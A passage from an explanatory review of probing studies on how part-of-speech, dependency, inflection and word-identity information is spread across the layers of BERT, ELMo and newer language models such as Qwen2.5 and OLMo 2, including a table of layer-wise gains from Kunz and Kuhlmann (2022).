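- **Determiners, pronouns and other closed classes**, which rarely gain new members, improved for about six layers and then mostly stayed level.
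- **Nouns and proper nouns** reached good scores early.
- **Verbs** kept improving for longer.
- **Adjectives and adverbs** became harder to identify in the upper layers.

The probes labelled some words correctly at one layer, wrongly at later layers, and then correctly again. In one test sentence the Dutch word "maar" was a conjunction, but the probes on layers 3 to 7 of multilingual BERT labelled it an adverb. The order of tasks held up in this retest, but a single best layer was a poor description of even the simplest task.

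Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, changed the measure instead. In a pipeline, they argue, a tagger belongs where it adds the tags, however long later programs keep them. A layer with a high score may only be passing on what a lower layer worked out. They therefore measured how much a layer adds to the one directly below it:

$$\text{gain}_\ell=\text{accuracy}([\mathbf{h}_\ell;\mathbf{h}_{\ell-1}])-\text{accuracy}(\mathbf{h}_{\ell-1})$$

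This method adapts conditional probing, which had compared every layer with the word alone. The study used two pairs of closely related tasks to make the comparison within each pair fair. In the first pair, a probe predicted part-of-speech tags and was scored separately on words with their most common tag and words with a less common one, which might include "back" as a verb. In the second pair, a probe predicted the position of a word's parent (the word it depends on) or its grandparent (the parent's parent). One would expect the second task in each pair to need higher layers.

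The table gives averages over seven 12-layer BERTs, each trained on a different language:

| Measure | Common tag | Less common tag | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with the best accuracy | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Layer with the largest gain | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of all gains in layers 1 to 3 | 76% | 77% | 67% | 61% |

The expected order holds for both pairs by best accuracy. By largest gain, the less common tags come first, and parents and grandparents are practically tied. The last row supports the expected order only for the second pair, where grandparents gain a little more from the higher layers. Most of the gains come in the first three layers for every task, and Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the most helpful features are surprisingly shallow.

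The best layer for less common tags also differed between languages, ranging from 4 to 11, although all seven networks have the same number of layers. The networks were trained on different texts and sometimes with different settings, so this variation can't be attributed to the languages themselves. It still makes an exact layer number from one BERT hard to generalise.

### Larger and more recent models

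Much of the research on syntax in transformers has used English and BERT. More recent probing studies of models such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 found the same broad sequence as in BERT, with parts of speech and dependencies in early layers, names and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations later. These models are trained to predict the next word, so the sequence is unlikely to be peculiar to BERT's training on filling in missing words. The agreement doesn't show whether some tasks rely on later layers because they depend more on meaning or because they connect words that are farther apart.

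The position of linguistic information can also shift with the training objective. XLNet and ELECTRA are closely related to BERT, but measured by description length, XLNet concentrates linguistic information in earlier layers and ELECTRA in deeper ones. The position can also shift as a single model trains. In copies of BERT saved at different stages of training, probes could at first read syntactic information only in layers 8 to 12, then in layers 4 to 8, and later in the early layers too.

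Another test avoids comparing unlike tasks by probing for two properties of the same word. Researchers ran it in six languages on 25 transformers, from the 12-layer BERT to a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. One property was the word's dictionary entry, so that "runs" and "ran" both count as "run". The other was its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Both labels describe the same word, so distance between words can't explain a difference between the results for the two properties.

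Linear probes could recover inflection at every layer, whereas word identity was clearest in the early layers and weakened higher up. During the training of OLMo 2 and Pythia, inflection settled early and word identity kept changing. Inflection evidently remains available well above the lower layers, where the pipeline account would mainly place such a fairly simple grammatical property. *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (2022) reports that the individual units most important for suffixes and morphology were mostly in the lower layers of the transformers it examined. The two findings are compatible because a property can remain readable in the upper layers even if its most important units are lower down.

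A property that probes could read accurately was not always easy to change. In models that compress their vectors into few dimensions in the middle layers, probes could still read inflection there, but adding a vector meant to change it had less effect. The researchers measured that effect with a classifier rather than the model's own predictions, so the result is weaker evidence than the causal tests on agreement.

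*Layer by Layer* reports that middle layers do well on text embedding tasks, but this doesn't settle the order in which properties appear across layers either. An embedding task may draw on many properties at once, so a good result from a middle layer doesn't mean that any one of them first appears there.

### What two layers can show

An appendix to *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* gives scalar-mix weights for ELMo on the same eight tasks. Layer 1 had the largest weight for every task, though the weights were only weakly concentrated for relations, proto-roles and coreference. By this measure, the tasks do not follow a sequence across ELMo's layers.

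The expected layer is also of limited use for comparing tasks in ELMo. With only two contextual layers, it must lie between 1 and 2 as long as neither layer lowers the score, and the first layer has an advantage because it introduces context. BERT's gains were also largest at the bottom, but its 23 further layers make it possible to see whether a task keeps improving and for how long, whereas in ELMo all later improvement would have to come from the second layer.

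ELMo's layer 2 is both its upper half and its last layer, directly below the output that predicts words. If layer 2 does worse on a task, the reason might be its depth or its closeness to the output, and researchers can't tell which from a two-layer network. They can separate the two in a deep transformer. In the 24-layer BERT, for instance, Liu and colleagues found that coreference was easiest to read at layer 21, so scores could rise through the upper half and still fall just before the output. The 4-layer LSTM separates depth from closeness to the output a little better than ELMo does, but it is a single network, and most of its scores already peaked at layer 1.

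The closest parallel between ELMo and the newer models is that word identity becomes harder to read in higher layers. Hewitt and Liang's control task showed this for ELMo's layer 2 compared with layer 1, although real part-of-speech tags are almost as easy to read from layer 2 as from layer 1. In the 25 transformers, word identity becomes harder to read over many more layers, while grammatical form stays readable.
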